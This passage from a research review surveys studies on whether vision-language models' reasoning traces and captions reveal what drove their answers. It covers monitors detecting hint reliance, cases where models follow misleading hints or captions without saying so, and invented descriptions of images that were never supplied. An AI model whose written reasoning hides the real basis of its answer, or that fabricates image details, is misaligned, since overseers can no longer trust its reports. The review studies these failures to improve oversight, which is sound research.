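The researchers tested 12 VLMs. Six were ordinary models, two were trained to imitate worked examples of reasoning, and four were trained to reason by reinforcement learning (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5). When a model's answer followed the cue, GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning trace relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it.

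Models in the first two groups almost never gave a cue as a reason, however much it affected their accuracy. The four models trained by reinforcement learning gave cues as reasons far more often, but less often for image cues than for text cues. Box thickness and left-right position hardly ever came up in their traces. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into its answers.

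Some traces contained contradictions. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can spot this without knowing what the cue was. But such contradictions were less common with image cues, which the models were also least likely to mention in their traces.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two sets of photographs that already contain misleading cues. In one, the model decides whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the background sometimes shows the wrong habitat. Individual models gave the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of their traces. In the other, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. One model gave the person's gender as a reason in 1% of its traces, and the other 11 never did.

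The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because gender may have affected only a few answers. A misleading background lowered accuracy by about 32 points on average, while gender changed it by only four or five. These photographs do not come in matched pairs, so nobody can tell which answers depended on gender.

The bird photographs also show that some image cues appear in traces. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that whether a cue appears depends on how reasonable it is. A lake is a sensible reason to call something a water bird, but a thick red outline is no reason to call an object close. If they are right, the cues missing from traces tend to be the ones a reviewer most needs to know about.

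### Telling whether the picture or the text drove the answer

A reviewer who does not know what cue to look for can still ask more generally whether the answer came from the picture or from the accompanying text. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces reveal this. Their test concerns monitorability, which is how reliably a reader can infer a given fact about the model's behaviour from its trace.

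To see how 18 VLMs arrived at their answers, the researchers first recorded the probability of each option after every reasoning step. Many models settled on their final answer before the first step or soon after it, and later steps mostly made that answer more probable. They call this "answer inertia". In a test with no limit on the number of steps, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B settled on its correct answers after 1.3 steps on average, and the reasoning-trained version after 4.8.

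Writing out its reasoning changed many of the reasoning-trained version's answers, so "inertia" is too strong a word for it. On 436 maths problems with diagrams and full text, it was right 127 times when it had to answer at once and 307 times after reasoning. When the whole problem was inside the image, the number rose from 108 to 254. The written steps are therefore worth reading, though they may not show which input the model relied on.

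To test that, the researchers took the maths problems that appeared entirely in the image and added a misleading hint as text. They attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor in one hint and claimed in another that the model had bribed a staff member for the solution. They included only problems that the model usually got right without a hint. Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without. Since the image contained all the information needed, any shift towards the hinted answer must have come from the text.

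The study tested two ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-VL and two reasoning-trained versions of Qwen3-VL. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, monitored their reasoning traces in two tasks. In the first, it was told about the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the second, it was not told about any hint and judged whether the answer was based on the image.

The monitor's score is essentially the product of its sensitivity, the share of hint-driven answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of other answers it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags every answer has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0.

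The researchers also adjust for how often a model picks the hinted option by chance. If it picks that option 10% of the time without the hint and 50% with it, the hint accounts for at least four-fifths of the hinted answers in the second case, and they judge the monitor's detection rate against that share.

For the ordinary models, the monitor did better when it looked for reliance on the image than when it looked for the hint. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, wrote that this was not among the options and chose 90°, the hinted answer. Its reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the monitor found nothing when it looked for the hint. When it looked for reliance on the image, it detected that the answer did not follow from the reasoning.

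The reasoning-trained models showed the opposite result. Their traces were more likely to mention the hint but also contained long, fluent descriptions of the diagram, which made the answer look as if it came from the image. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of 2√3, which was option D. It then noted that the professor had given C, checked its calculation, found it correct and still answered C. The monitor looking for the hint caught this, but the other classified the answer as based on the image.

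In that example, the trace contains the real reason for the answer, and a person who read to the end would find it. The monitor was also instructed not to count an answer as based on the image if the answer contradicted what the model had observed there. So part of the problem is how the monitor reads the trace. A more careful reader might do better, although GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original monitor when the researchers tried it with one hint on two of the models.

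### A false sentence in the reasoning

A model's written reasoning might still be useful for inspection if the model used the image to correct its own mistakes as it wrote. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested this by writing the first sentence of the reasoning themselves and letting the model continue. In one example, they gave the model a photograph of a tennis player in black shorts, asked what colour the shorts were, and began its reasoning with "The tennis player's shorts are blue".

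The experiment tested ten open VLMs with 7 to 35 billion parameters on 3,000 questions, divided equally between everyday photographs, charts, and maths problems printed as images. Each model's results included only questions it answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one. With a neutral opening sentence about examining the image carefully, accuracy on these questions was 94% to 96%, so adding a sentence lowered accuracy only slightly by itself.

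The researchers then repeated the test with text in place of the image, using a description for photographs, the data table for charts, and the original wording for maths problems. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly despite the false sentence, counting only questions they could answer from either form.

| Model | Photographs: image | Photographs: text | Charts: image | Charts: text | Maths: image | Maths: text |
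|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84.9 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.2 | 96.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.3 | 52.0 | 78.6 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.7 | 82.9 | 74.5 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.9 | 92.7 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 70.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.5 | 95.1 | 57.3 | 96.1 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.3 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 35.2 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
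| Average of all ten | 50.1 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 86.9 |

On photographs, models recovered from the false sentence half the time when given the image and 86% of the time when given text. The gap was about nine percentage points on both charts and maths. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number often conflicts with other printed evidence or leads to an odd result, whereas a false detail in a photograph, such as blue shorts instead of black, can be as plausible as the true one.

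Qwen3.6-35B was the only model that recovered significantly more often with images than with text, and it did so on photographs and charts but not on maths. In one example, a boy had short hair and the false sentence was that his hair was long. The model located the hair and examined its length when given the photograph, but when given the description it stopped reasoning straight after the false sentence and answered "long". The closely related Qwen3.5-35B followed the usual pattern, so this behaviour can change from one version of a model to the next.

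*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) argues that tests like this, in which every question has a correct answer, cannot distinguish unfaithful reasoning from question difficulty. Lyu and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. On photograph questions where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 99%, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time on average. The models could therefore follow the false sentence even when the question was not difficult for them.

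Another objection is that models may treat a false sentence that someone else inserted differently from their own mistakes. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided editing traces partly because it puts models in an unfamiliar situation. But Lyu and colleagues used the same inserted sentence with images and with text, so this does not explain the gap between the two.

### What the gap means for captions

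Earlier experiments compared how accurately models answer from text and from pixels, but this one tests whether they detect false claims. On photographs, most models did this far more reliably when given a description. A model that checks someone's reasoning may therefore catch more errors if it has a good caption as well as the image.

The caption has to contain the relevant fact. The researchers had the descriptions of photographs written without the questions, and in a sample of 500, 110 left out the detail that the question was about, so a clause stating it had to be added to each. These clauses also made the test easier. The gap between text and image averaged 49 points on those 110 questions and 31 points on the other 390. A wrong caption would be worse than one that leaves the fact out, because a claim that repeats the caption's error would pass a check against the caption.

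### Correct answers with false reasoning

Even when models recovered from the false sentence, they often didn't mention it in their traces. Two language models, Claude and Gemini, sorted a sample of 3,000 traces by how the model handled the false sentence. By their counts, 55% to 61% of correct answers came from traces in which the model used the true fact without mentioning the false one, and only 21% to 26% came from traces in which it pointed out the contradiction.

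In one such case, the problem was to find x if 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the inserted sentence gave the exponent on the left as 10. MiMo-VL-7B wrote the equation with the correct exponent and answered 4, without commenting on the false sentence. A reviewer who saw that sentence in the trace would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the answer depended on it.

The final answer can also contradict the whole trace. In 2,914 cases the reasoning ended with the false answer, but in 742 of these the model then gave the right one. Correcting an error in a trace is therefore a poor test of whether the error mattered, because the model may already have ignored it.

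The wording of a trace doesn't reliably show whether the model checked the image, either. When the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", nearly every model recovered from it less often. With that opening, MiMo-VL-7B used the wrong exponent and answered 5. On the printed maths problems, Qwen3.6-35B's recovery rate fell from 85% to 43%. The claim to have looked at the image made the model less likely to check it, and a person might well react the same way.

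Telling the model to check the image helps only somewhat. When Lyu and colleagues added "Let me check this condition against the image" after a false opening sentence, recovery on photographs rose by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. But the instruction also led some models to doubt true statements. On charts, it lowered Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy with a true opening sentence from 100% to 80%.

A more effective approach was to train two models on examples in which the reasoning checks the false sentence against the image and corrects it. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate across the three question types rose from 61% to 88%, and MiMo-VL-7B's rose from 70% to 85%. Training on the same questions with true opening sentences raised InternVL3.5-8B's rate only to 70% and lowered MiMo-VL-7B's to 59%.

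### When the caption is wrong and the image is right

A caption-assisted pipeline gives the model both a caption and the image, in the hope that each will make up for the other's faults. If the two disagree, the model may follow the caption rather than the image.

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two short descriptions for each question about an image, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a specific wrong answer. Ten VLMs then answered with the image and one of the descriptions, after a warning that the text might contain errors. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models, in per cent, with the image alone and with the image and the wrong description.

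| Model | Photographs: image | Photographs: wrong text added | Documents: image | Documents: wrong text added | Visual maths: image | Visual maths: wrong text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 73.6 | 58.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 69.4 | 38.2 | 52.3 | 23.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 68.8 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 19.8 |
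| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 90.5 | 57.5 | 55.4 | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 53.6 | 10.0 | 35.8 | 19.7 |

The two strongest commercial models mostly relied on the image for photographs and documents, but both lost accuracy on maths. The small open models did much worse, and being good at reading images evidently does not prevent this. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest accuracy of the six on photographs and documents when given only the image, but it lost more than 30 points on both when the wrong text was added.

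Correct descriptions helped, but by less than wrong ones hurt. On photographs, the right description raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 85.5% to 92.8%, a gain of about 7 points against a loss of about 35. If every caption either stated the needed fact correctly or got it wrong, and p is the share that got it right, adding captions would pay off only when:

92.8p + 50.8(1 − p) > 85.5

This requires p to be above 0.83, or above 0.80 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Captions that merely omit the fact would do little harm, since unrelated Wikipedia text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by less than two points.

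Good captions may well meet this threshold. In CapProbe, a reader given the best captions correctly answered 93% of the questions it did not decline. That may be why adding a caption can raise average accuracy while also introducing new errors. But the calculation is rough, because GPT-4o deliberately made the incorrect descriptions misleading. A real captioner's mistakes may be less harmful, or they may mostly involve details that are hard to see, which the reasoner is least able to correct. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the text when they were unsure of the image and confident of the text.

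Simple remedies had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only reduced how often it followed the text from 16.8% to 14.2%. Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT did somewhat better, but the 34-billion-parameter version still scored only 42.9% on photographs with wrong text, down from 83.0%. Phi-3.5, the only model the researchers tested for input order, followed the text more often when the text came before the image.

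These models date from 2024, but Lyu and colleagues found a similar weakness in models from 2025 and 2026 when they moved the false sentence from the start of the reasoning to the user's prompt. This part of their experiment most resembles giving a model a wrong caption. On photograph questions that the models could otherwise answer, they were right only 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.5% for charts and 88.5% for printed maths.

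Moving the false sentence from the reasoning to the prompt had opposite effects on different models. On photographs, Gemma 4 26B recovered 84% of the time when the sentence was in its reasoning but only 37% when it was in the prompt, while Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate rose from 17% to 64%. A model's ability to correct its own reasoning therefore does not predict how it will treat a wrong caption. The prompt presented the sentence as a plain statement from the user, and a label such as "machine-written caption" might change the result.

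On this evidence, several of these VLMs might well have answered "cylinder" for the CLEVR scene with the half-hidden yellow cube if they had received the misleading caption along with the image.

Fang, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (2026) that models can recognise what is in an image and still give the answer that the words make most likely. In their example, the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text alone suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. When four small VLMs stuck with the wrong word, they still said yes 64% to 93% of the time when asked whether the right thing was in the picture. However, yes was always the correct answer to those questions. When the correct answer was no, as with "Are the women playing volleyball?", the same models were right only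 16% to 30% of the time. They may have said yes to most questions, in which case the high figures are weak evidence of what they recognised.

Training can reduce the influence of wrong text, but it can also lower accuracy when the text is correct. Deng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 examples that included correct, wrong and irrelevant descriptions. With wrong text, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs rose from 50.8% to 82.7%, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's from 28.7% to 71.3%. With correct text, their accuracy fell by about five points, to around 87%. After training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 84.2% from the image alone, so a correct description raised its accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 7 before.

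## Whether people and automated checkers can catch a bad caption

Inspecting a caption-only pipeline means checking whether the caption is true, whether it omits something that matters, and whether the reasoner used it the way it appears to have.

| Check | Needs the image? | What a reviewer can do with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caption true? | Yes | Look for contradictions within the caption or between several captions |
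| Does it omit something that matters? | Usually | Notice that the question asks about something the caption never mentions |
| Did the reasoner use it as it appears to? | No | Edit the caption and rerun the reasoner |

In the CLEVR example from *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, the false phrase "cylindrical or rounded" sounds as plausible as the true ones around it. Omissions can be just as hard to notice. If a scene has nine objects and the caption lists eight, the reasoner will count eight, and nothing in the caption will show that one is missing.

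### Blind readers and wrong captions

People who cannot see the picture provide the best evidence on how well anyone can judge a caption from its text. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) interviewed six blind or visually impaired Twitter users as they went through 14 tweets with machine-written captions. Four captions were completely wrong, and four more lacked important information. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and many captions also began with a disclaimer.

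Participants still believed many of the wrong captions. When a caption did not fit the tweet, they tended to invent a story to connect them. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant decided that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would explain the remark about best days.

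The same participant said she trusted captions only about half the time and normally asked her daughter about a photo before sharing it, but she said she would probably have shared this one as a picture of a skateboarder. Another participant expected only small mistakes. He thought the "tennis racquet" in one caption might be a badminton racquet, but the picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David.

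MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 100 visually impaired people rated ten captions. Some received positive disclaimers ("I'm only sort of confident that's...") and others negative ones ("I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is..."). When a caption clashed with its tweet, negative wording lowered average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. It also lowered ratings of how much the caption helped people understand the image, from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Stating confidence as a percentage instead of in words made no significant difference.

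MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording, but it helps people catch a false caption only when the caption fits its tweet poorly. Two of the four captions that fitted their tweets well were also false. One described a bear swimming where the picture showed two otters, and the other mistook basil for broccoli. Negative wording slightly raised the helpfulness ratings of captions that fitted, which the researchers count as a benefit, but for these two it was a harm. The software's confidence was no safeguard either. It assigned 98% confidence to a caption describing a horse in a green field when the picture showed an alligator crossing a golf course.

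The experiment also shows that people can tell little about what a description omits. Each description was the same under every disclaimer, but when the software's confidence was low, people rated the descriptions as more detailed if the disclaimer was negative (2.0 against 1.8 out of 3). They could not compare the text with the picture, so the wording of the disclaimer influenced how complete they thought the description was.

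These ratings measured trust and usefulness, so they do not show what share of errors people would catch if they were looking for them. The captions were also much worse than today's. Modern captions contain fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice because modern captioners are less likely to make obvious mistakes, such as describing a skateboarder in the image from a political tweet.

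High trust has persisted with newer models. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an image-description app for two weeks. The app's descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 on average, but 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained hallucinations. Participants reported high trust and satisfaction, though all were experienced users. Pipelines in which a reasoner sends questions to a VLM involve similar exchanges, so a good first description may make a reviewer trust later answers too much.

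An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a VLM wrongly answers that a photograph shows noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. Someone who can't see the photograph has no reason to doubt these details.

### Comparing several captions

Readers can check a caption without seeing the image by asking for several descriptions and looking for disagreements. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people. They were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims when given the variations between responses than when given a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred having the variations.

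Comparing several responses can expose a model's mistakes when they change from one response to the next, but not when the same mistake recurs, as when the VLM in Nguyen and colleagues' test repeatedly placed a woman behind a man who was beside her. Seeing the variations also lowered people's overall trust in the responses, which is useful if they came to doubt mainly the false claims. Catching errors doesn't by itself show that they did, because a reviewer who doubts everything will also catch every error.

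### Where errors fall in a long caption

A reviewer who has the image but little time needs to know which parts of a caption to check first. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined where errors occur in captions that six VLMs wrote for 198 images. They had a language model split a person's detailed description of each image into single claims, such as the colour of a dog. Another language model then judged whether the machine caption supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim, and identified the relevant words.

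The researchers divided each caption into quarters by sentence. They counted a sentence as supported if it matched at least one of the person's claims, as contradicted if it only conflicted with them, and as generic if it did neither. The table shows average percentages for the six VLMs, with more weight on sentences about fine details.

| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
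|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52.7 | 37.0 | 10.3 |
| Second quarter | 45.3 | 47.3 | 7.4 |
| Third quarter | 43.4 | 46.8 | 9.9 |
| Last quarter | 33.3 | 38.6 | 28.1 |

Contradictions were most common in the middle of captions. Captions usually open with the main subject, then move on to smaller objects, attributes and relations, which are harder to get right. The endings were vaguer, describing a calm and pleasant atmosphere, for example. Three of the six VLMs had fewer contradictions in the last quarter than in the first. A reviewer who checks only the opening of a caption will therefore miss the part with the most contradictions, which is also likely to contain the details a reasoner needs.

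The positions are more reliable than the contradiction rates. Rates of 37% to 47% are hard to reconcile with CapProbe, where a reader using the best captions answered only 5% of questions wrongly. Hu and colleagues compared captions with a person's description rather than with the image, so a mistake or gap in that description can make a true sentence look contradicted or generic. They found almost no contradictions when they ran the same analysis on the human descriptions, but this was nearly certain because the claims came from those descriptions.

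They also trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM with rewards for supported details in the middle of a caption and a penalty for generic sentences at the end. After training, contradictions rose by 3.6 points from the first quarter to the middle instead of 9.6, and the supported share of the last quarter increased from 29.0% to 43.6%. But on one of the two image sets, the captions grew from 257 tokens to 412 and the facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.5 to 3.4, so a person has to read more text to check each fact.

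### Descriptions of images that were never there

A detailed caption doesn't prove that the captioner received an image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without the pictures to frontier models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a mirage. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

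The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues tested the models mainly through APIs. The companies' consumer apps invented details less often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

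The chest X-ray result is the most extreme, though it does not come from a frontier model. The researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same set, still without the X-rays, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

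The result reflects benchmark leakage and does not show that frontier models ignore X-rays when they have them. More important for inspection, the text-only model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a person reading them would assume that they described an X-ray.

In a caption pipeline, an upload could fail or software could drop a file between steps, and the captioner might then invent a caption for the missing image. The reasoner might draw a sound conclusion from that caption. Reviewers would notice the error at once if they had the picture, but not from the text alone. The risk is probably greater with question-aware captions, because the question indicates what the picture should contain.

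One automatic check is to run the captioner again without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that if a model's output hardly changes when the image is removed, the output is not based on the image. Comparing captions from different models should also help, since GPT-5 and Claude would have disagreed about the tissue. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to detect mirages from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. This requires access to the captioner's internals, which readable captions were supposed to make unnecessary.

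### Working out what the reasoner used

Even when a caption is true and complete, a reviewer may misjudge which parts of it affected the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people make this kind of judgement about reasoning traces, using DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen-3's solutions to 15 school maths problems. The problems had no images or captions, so the study bears only indirectly on caption pipelines.

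To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers removed one earlier sentence from a trace and had the model write the next step again. If the new step had a clearly different meaning, the original step depended on the removed sentence. They turned off random sampling so that chance could not cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they had to choose which of four marked sentences a later step depended on. They also saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote when the correct one was missing. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and spending longer on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

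People averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Their ideas about how the text worked therefore sometimes misled them.

One question shows why the task was so hard. It uses a problem that asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably choose the one that restates the problem and includes the 60-metre figure.

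Removing the restatement changed nothing because the model could still get the 60 metres from the original problem. When the other sentence was removed, the model took up a different point next. The test therefore measures what determines the next sentence, including its order and phrasing, which is not quite the same as which facts support the conclusion. Someone who fails the test might still notice a wrong multiplication. The result is evidence against trusting a reader's impression of how a model used its text, but it doesn't show that people cannot find errors in that text.

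In a caption-only pipeline, a reviewer can test what the reasoner used by editing the caption and running the reasoner again. But if the caption repeats a fact or implies it elsewhere, deleting one mention might not change the answer even if the reasoner relied on the fact.

### The same judge with captions and with images

Automated checkers can also work from captions, which takes less compute than giving them images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured the difference this makes. They gave VLMs questions with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray), or a wrong image of another kind. A judge model, GPT-5.5, decided whether each response was a mirage, meaning an answer given as if the right image were there.

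The judge normally received a caption of the VLM's input image. The researchers reran the judge with the images themselves on 12,000 responses from four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it reached the same verdict 97.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.951.

| Image given to the VLM | Same verdict (%) | Mirage only with caption | Mirage only with image |
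|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 99.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong image, another kind | 98.3 | 45 | 22 |
| Wrong image, same kind | 95.5 | 113 | 66 |
| All 12,000 responses | 97.9 | 162 | 93 |

With captions, the judge flagged slightly more responses (32.2% against 31.6%). This is likely because a VLM sometimes correctly described a detail of the wrong image that the caption omitted, so the judge had no evidence that the detail was real. A checker that relies on a caption can thus wrongly flag true details.

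This task is unusually easy to do from captions. Each caption had at most 12 words and gave only the type of image and its main subject, which is enough to tell that a question about a colon does not belong with a photograph of a beer bottle. A third of the images were blank and shared one fixed caption, so no captioner could get them wrong. Agreement was lowest for images of the same kind, where a short label may fit both the right picture and the wrong one. Checking whether a 300-word caption gets every object's position right would require far more detail, and nearly all of it would have to come from another caption, which might contain its own errors.

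The two versions of the judge could also agree and both be wrong. In a separate audit of 420 responses, annotators who could see the images labelled each response. The judge with captions caught about 96% of the responses they labelled as mirages, but they agreed with only 60% of the ones it flagged, and kappa was 0.628. Part of the disagreement came from garbled responses, which the judge counted as mirages and the annotators did not. Counting these responses as mirages raises kappa to 0.837.

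Even with the image in front of them, the two annotators gave different labels to 99 of the 420 responses. They disagreed on 13 of the 140 responses with blank images and on 46 of the 140 with wrong images of the same kind. Being able to check a description against the image does not make the check reliable.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The most direct test of whether captions make reasoning easier to inspect would compare how well people find errors in caption-only and direct image pipelines. No published study appears to have done this. The research on blind readers has no condition in which a reviewer can consult the picture, and Levy and colleagues' participants had neither pictures nor captions.

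Such a test would use one VLM in three arrangements: caption-only, direct and caption-assisted. The VLM would write its own descriptions, and in the direct arrangement it would write out its reasoning.

Sighted participants would see the question, the answer and everything the model wrote, and half would also see the image. They would decide whether the answer was right and, if not, mark the first false or unjustified sentence. Computer-generated scenes would be a good starting point because the researchers would know every object's true properties. Photographs and diagrams should follow, since simple generated scenes are unusually easy to describe.

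Each arrangement should have the same share of wrong answers, or participants could do better in one just by being more suspicious. The wrong answers should include false descriptions, omissions and reasoning errors, all made by the model itself, since planted errors may be easier to spot. The researchers would need to record how many errors each person caught, how many correct answers they rejected and how long they took.

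The test would have to be fairly large. If people catch a share p₁ of the wrong answers in one arrangement and p₂ in another, the number of judgments of wrong answers needed in each is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 350 judgments per arrangement. More are needed if each person judges many answers, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

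To test the third check, participants could also predict how a specific edit to the description would change the answer. The researchers would then make the edit and rerun the model. In the caption-assisted arrangement, the model might keep its answer because it still has the image, and people may not expect that.

The caption-assisted arrangement matters most for interpreting the results. If people caught more errors with it than with the direct arrangement, and as many as with caption-only, the benefit would come from having a written description, and there would be no need to withhold the image from the reasoner. If they caught more with caption-only than with either of the others, that would be the first direct evidence that withholding the image helps people inspect the reasoning.
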